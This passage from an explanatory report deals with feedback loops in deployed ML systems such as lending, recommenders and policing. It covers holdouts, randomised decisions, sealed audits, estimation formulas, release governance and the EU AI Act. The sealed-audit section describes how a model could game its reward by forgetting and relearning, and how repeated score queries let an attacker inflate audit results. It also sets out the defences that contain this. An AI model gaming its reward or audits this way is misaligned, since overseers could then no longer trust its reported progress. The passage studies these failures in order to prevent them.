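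*Long-Term Risks in ML Systems* suggests that developers ask three questions before deployment: which loops could emerge, what they could damage, and what would break them. FairSense, from the same researchers, then simulates many possible futures and looks for the few parameters that affect them most. For the lender, one such parameter is how strongly predictions affect defaults. The prediction settles at 11% if each extra point of predicted default adds a tenth of a point of actual default, at 20% if it adds half a point, and at 50% if it adds eight-tenths.

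A simulation includes only the loops that somebody thought of, so the lender also needs evidence from the running system.

### Holdouts and randomised decisions

A holdout is a group of people whose treatment doesn't depend on the system. The lender could pick 500 of these borrowers at random and charge them the standard rate whatever the model predicts. About 50 of them, or 10%, would default, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. Among everyone else, 20% would default, and this difference would reveal the loop that the accuracy test missed.

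A holdout has to run for as long as the harm takes to appear, and the operator has to maintain two systems while it runs. If the new system is an improvement, people in the holdout miss out on it. The new system may also still influence them. On X, people who turned off the ranked feed still followed accounts it had led them to, so a holdout there would ideally consist of new users. But even new users would read posts by people who write to rank well. To measure that effect, a site would have to hold out whole communities or countries, and it has far fewer of those than users.

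The lender also can't use a holdout on interest rates to learn about applicants it refuses. It would have to approve some of them at random. Suppose 1,000 applicants fall just below its threshold, and the model expects 35% of them to default. The lender gives each a 10% chance of a loan. Of the 100 who get one, 20 default, so the model overstated the risk (the margin of error is about eight points). If the lender earns £500 on a repaid loan and a default costs it £3,000, it loses £20,000 on the experiment.

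The lender also needs to log each applicant's chance of approval at the time of the decision. An approved applicant with a 10% chance is weighted to represent ten similar applicants, and one with a 5% chance to represent 20. The same kind of weighting could correct police records for uneven patrols. If the lender varied the chances without logging them, it might be unable to reconstruct the weights later. Very small chances save money but give poor estimates. With a 1% chance, only about ten of the 1,000 would get loans, and the margin of error would be around 25 points.

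It is difficult to test a new model fairly without randomised data. The primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes how tests on past logs favour models that behave like the existing system. If a site never showed a viewer a certain film, its log contains no click from her on it. A new model that recommends the film gets no credit, even if she would have loved it.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes random recommendations as one immediate way to avoid a loop. It also develops an alternative that estimates how recommendations affect the ratings people give, so that the system can account for its own influence. The alternative spares users from random suggestions, but it relies on assumptions about cause and effect.

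### Where chance should not decide

A random loan can do more harm than a random film recommendation, because it can leave someone in debt rather than just waste an evening. Randomised trials in medicine usually require that experts be unsure which option is better. The same requirement is a sensible starting point for randomising decisions about loans, patrols and care.

A lender shouldn't approve a loan that it has good reason to think the applicant can't repay. It could limit the lottery to small loans and to applicants close to the threshold. It could also randomise only in applicants' favour, charging some less than the model suggests and nobody more.

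Randomising patrols affects residents who never agreed to be part of an experiment. Moving officers away from a dangerous street may leave people there unprotected, and sending them to a quiet one may lead to needless stops. A police force could consult the neighbourhoods first, respond to emergency calls as usual and randomise only spare patrol time. In the Los Angeles trial, officers used either an analyst's map or an algorithm's, chosen at random, so they always had a plausible reason to be where they were.

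A hospital shouldn't withhold care that it knows a patient needs. But if 300 equally ill patients qualify for 100 places on a programme, a lottery is a fair way to choose, and it also shows whether the programme helps. Sometimes an operator can randomise the information instead of the service. In the Colorado child-protection trial, whether a team saw a family's score was random, but the team still decided whether to investigate.

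A lender that randomises approvals only near its threshold gets no evidence from this about whether people far below it would repay. It may have to rely on outcomes recorded elsewhere, such as whether applicants it refused repaid other lenders.

### Comparing the proxy with a withheld outcome

Even clean data can measure the wrong thing, so the operator also needs to measure an outcome that is closer to the goal and that the optimiser never receives as a reward or as training data. In Battleship Numberline, this outcome could have been the score on the short maths quiz.

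Such outcomes often arrive late. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a podcast recommender whose target was listeners' activity over 60 days. New shows have little 60-day data, so the researchers used early signals to predict that activity. In an A/B test against a system that waited for the full 60 days, this system showed people fewer of the shows that later turned out to hold listeners poorly. The researchers could check the early signals only because they had kept measuring 60-day activity. But this activity is still a form of engagement, and it doesn't show whether people were glad they had listened.

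The comparison should also cover each group of users separately. Suppose a change raises watch time for everyone, but satisfaction rises by two points among existing users, who make up 90% of the audience, and falls by eight points among new users. Average satisfaction still rises by one point, so watch time looks like a good proxy. *PROXIMA* (2026) presents a method for scoring proxies that looks for groups in which the proxy gives the wrong signal, and proposes using such groups as an early warning of Goodhart's law.

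A withheld measure can itself become a target if the optimiser keeps receiving its results. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, studied when this happens. They reward a model for reducing its prediction error on a fixed set of cases that it can't choose, alter or inspect:

reward = error before the update − error after it.

If the error goes from 10 to 8, back up to 10 and down to 8 again, the rewards are 2, −2 and 2. They add up to 2, which is the real improvement. If the operator ignored the negative reward, the total would be 4, and a model could increase its total reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing.

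A real audit contains a limited number of cases, so its score is only an estimate. Let Δ be the largest gap between the audit score and the true error for any model that training could produce. Mittal and Gupta prove that the total reward can exceed the real improvement by at most 2Δ, however long training continues. If training could produce N different models and there are n randomly chosen audit cases, then with probability 1 − p

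Δ ≤ R × √(ln(2N/p) / 2n),

where R is the range of possible errors. With errors between 0 and 1, 1,000 possible models, 10,000 cases and p = 5%, the limit on the overstatement is 0.046.

The guarantee becomes useless if a model is flexible enough to memorise the audit cases. In experiments with grid puzzles, a model trained directly on a panel of 24 audit cases appeared to improve by 2.39 points but was 1.50 points worse on fresh cases. An attacker who could see only the scores but request them repeatedly inflated the result to about twice the permitted limit in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores, drawing a fresh sample of cases for each one, or releasing a score only once kept the attack within the limit. Scoring the model on data it had selected itself overstated its progress by a factor of about 40.

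"Goodhart-resistant" here means only that the reward provably tracks the audit. The proof can't show that the audit tracks the goal, so a sealed audit of watch time would reward real gains in watch time whether or not viewers benefited. The lender would also have to draw its audit cases from the holdout, since its own rates have affected everyone else. A fixed set of cases goes out of date, so somebody has to decide when to replace it.

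### Estimating feedback strength

An operator without a holdout can sometimes estimate the strength of the loop from its own models. In Hardt's equations, three successive predictions f₁, f₂ and f₃ are enough:

β = (1 + δ) × (f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁),

where δ is the penalty on large predictions. In the earlier example, the predictions for video B were 0.80, 1.36 and 1.752, with no penalty. They rose by 0.56 and then by 0.392, so β is 0.392/0.56, or 0.7.

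The operator can then recover the stable signal, the part of watch time that doesn't depend on the model, by calculating (1 + δ)f₂ − βf₁. For video B, this is 1.36 − 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.80. For video A, the predictions 1.0, 1.5 and 1.75 give a β of 0.5 and a stable signal of 1.0. After three retrainings, the operator could see that A should rank above B, even though B's prediction has just overtaken A's.

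The calculation works whether or not the predictions are settling, but it depends on several assumptions:

- Watch time responds to the prediction in a straight line.
- The site uses each new model exactly as trained, with the same penalty every time.
- There is enough data that sampling error doesn't matter.
- The stable signal and β stay the same throughout.

Small errors in the predictions can greatly change the estimate of β. If each of B's three predictions could be off by 0.05, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.07, and with a β above 1 the predictions would never converge. Waiting makes the estimate less reliable, because the changes shrink as the predictions converge. By the tenth retraining, B's prediction rises by only 0.03.

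A change in the environment can make the estimate wrong even with perfect data. Suppose a school holiday raises B's stable signal from 0.8 to 1.0 just before the third retraining. The third prediction is then 1.952 instead of 1.752, and the formula gives a β of 1.06. The loop would appear to be a runaway one, although the true β is still 0.7. If the stable signal had instead dropped by 0.2, the estimate would be 0.34 and the loop would look weak. Hardt shows that when the stable signal and β can both drift, β can't be identified from successive models without further assumptions.

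A small randomised test would avoid this problem. In the same week, the site could promote B to half its viewers as if the prediction were 0.80, and to the other half as if it were 1.36. The holiday would affect both halves equally. Their average watch times would differ by 0.392, which again gives a β of 0.7.

### Who may stop the system

An operator who waits for bad results before discussing limits will be tempted to explain those results away. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes that the business owner, the model's owner and the risk department agree on two thresholds for each metric before they see any results. The outer threshold is the minimum acceptable level, and the inner one is the level at which the organisation can expand the system without extra controls. A strong result on one metric can't make up for a failure on another.

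For the lender, the metric could be the gap between default rates inside and outside the holdout, with thresholds of five and two percentage points. The gap in the example is 10 points, with an error range of about 7 to 13, so the model fails. If the range were 1 to 7, it would include both thresholds, and the lender would need more data before deciding.

An inconclusive test shouldn't count as a pass. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026), which deals with changes that have no statistically significant effect, recommends a score that gets worse as the measurements get noisier. This prevents a team from getting a harmful change past the limits by running a small test.

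However, stopping the system automatically for every breach would cause frequent interruptions. If the operator checks 20 independent metrics a week, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be at least one false alarm in about 64% of weeks. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a design for checking systems that answer questions from documents, sorts metrics into those that are only reported, those that trigger a human review and those that block a release. Serious failures on a fixed list, such as leaking personal data, block the release even if someone has set the metric for them to "report only".

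A rise in overrides, complaints from the people affected, or a date set in advance could also trigger a review. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system is working well. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) studied ten countries from 2016 to 2024 and found some evidence that publicly recorded AI failures became less likely as governments moved more services online. Better systems could explain this, but so could failures that never became public.

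Niu recommends that the people with authority over releases be independent of those who optimise the proxy. A product manager whose bonus depends on watch time would lose money by stopping a system that raises it. Niu wants a record of decisions, including releases the reviewers delayed or blocked, as proof of independence. That record could become a proxy too, because reviewers rewarded for the number of releases they block might block harmless ones.

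Reviewers need more information than the dashboard shows. For automated welfare decisions, Niu proposes a file on each case that lists the data the system used, the data it found but left out, and the reasons. The lender's reviewers would also need the holdout results, the logged probabilities and the agreed thresholds. Niu also proposes attaching a written critique to each important output and recording how the reviewers resolved the disagreement. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to answer its testers' worries about GPT-4o in writing, though it could still have gone ahead with the release. Niu bases these proposals on history and case studies and does not test whether they catch more failures.

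### Checking that it has recovered

To end its loop, the lender has to stop using the model's predictions to set rates, for example by giving this whole group the standard rate. Switching off retraining isn't enough, because the existing model would keep predicting 20% and borrowers would keep paying the higher rate.

New loans should then default at the same rate as loans in the holdout. If most defaults happen within a year, the lender will need about a year to confirm this. Its old data will still reflect the loop. If it trains on the last four years of loans, with equal numbers each year, the average default rate in the data will still be 17.5% after one year without the loop. A model trained on these data would at first predict too high a default rate, and if the lender went back to setting rates as before, the prediction would climb to 20% again. The lender could instead train only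 on loans made at the standard rate.

Some effects remain after the model has recovered. Borrowers who defaulted because of the higher rate still have damaged credit scores, and the lender would have to find them and correct their records.

### What EU law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Under the 2024 wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures.

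This requirement applies only to high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement but not ordinary video recommendation. It doesn't specify whether a system "continues to learn" if its engineers retrain it every few months. It also refers to "possibly biased outputs", which may not describe the lender's predictions, since they were accurate once its rates had pushed defaults up to match them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 more generally.

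Article 14 covers all high-risk systems, whether or not they keep learning. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override outputs and halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar control. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

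Most of these powers concern single outputs, so they help more with reviewing cases than with detecting loops. Neither article requires a holdout, a withheld measure or an authority independent of the product team that can stop the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, also points out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it.

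As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, as the National Law Review explains, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and set these dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as credit assessment and law enforcement (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
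| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private company's system already in use before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The lender could therefore argue that routine retraining changes the model's parameters but not its design, and that a loop already running in 2027 falls outside Article 15(4).
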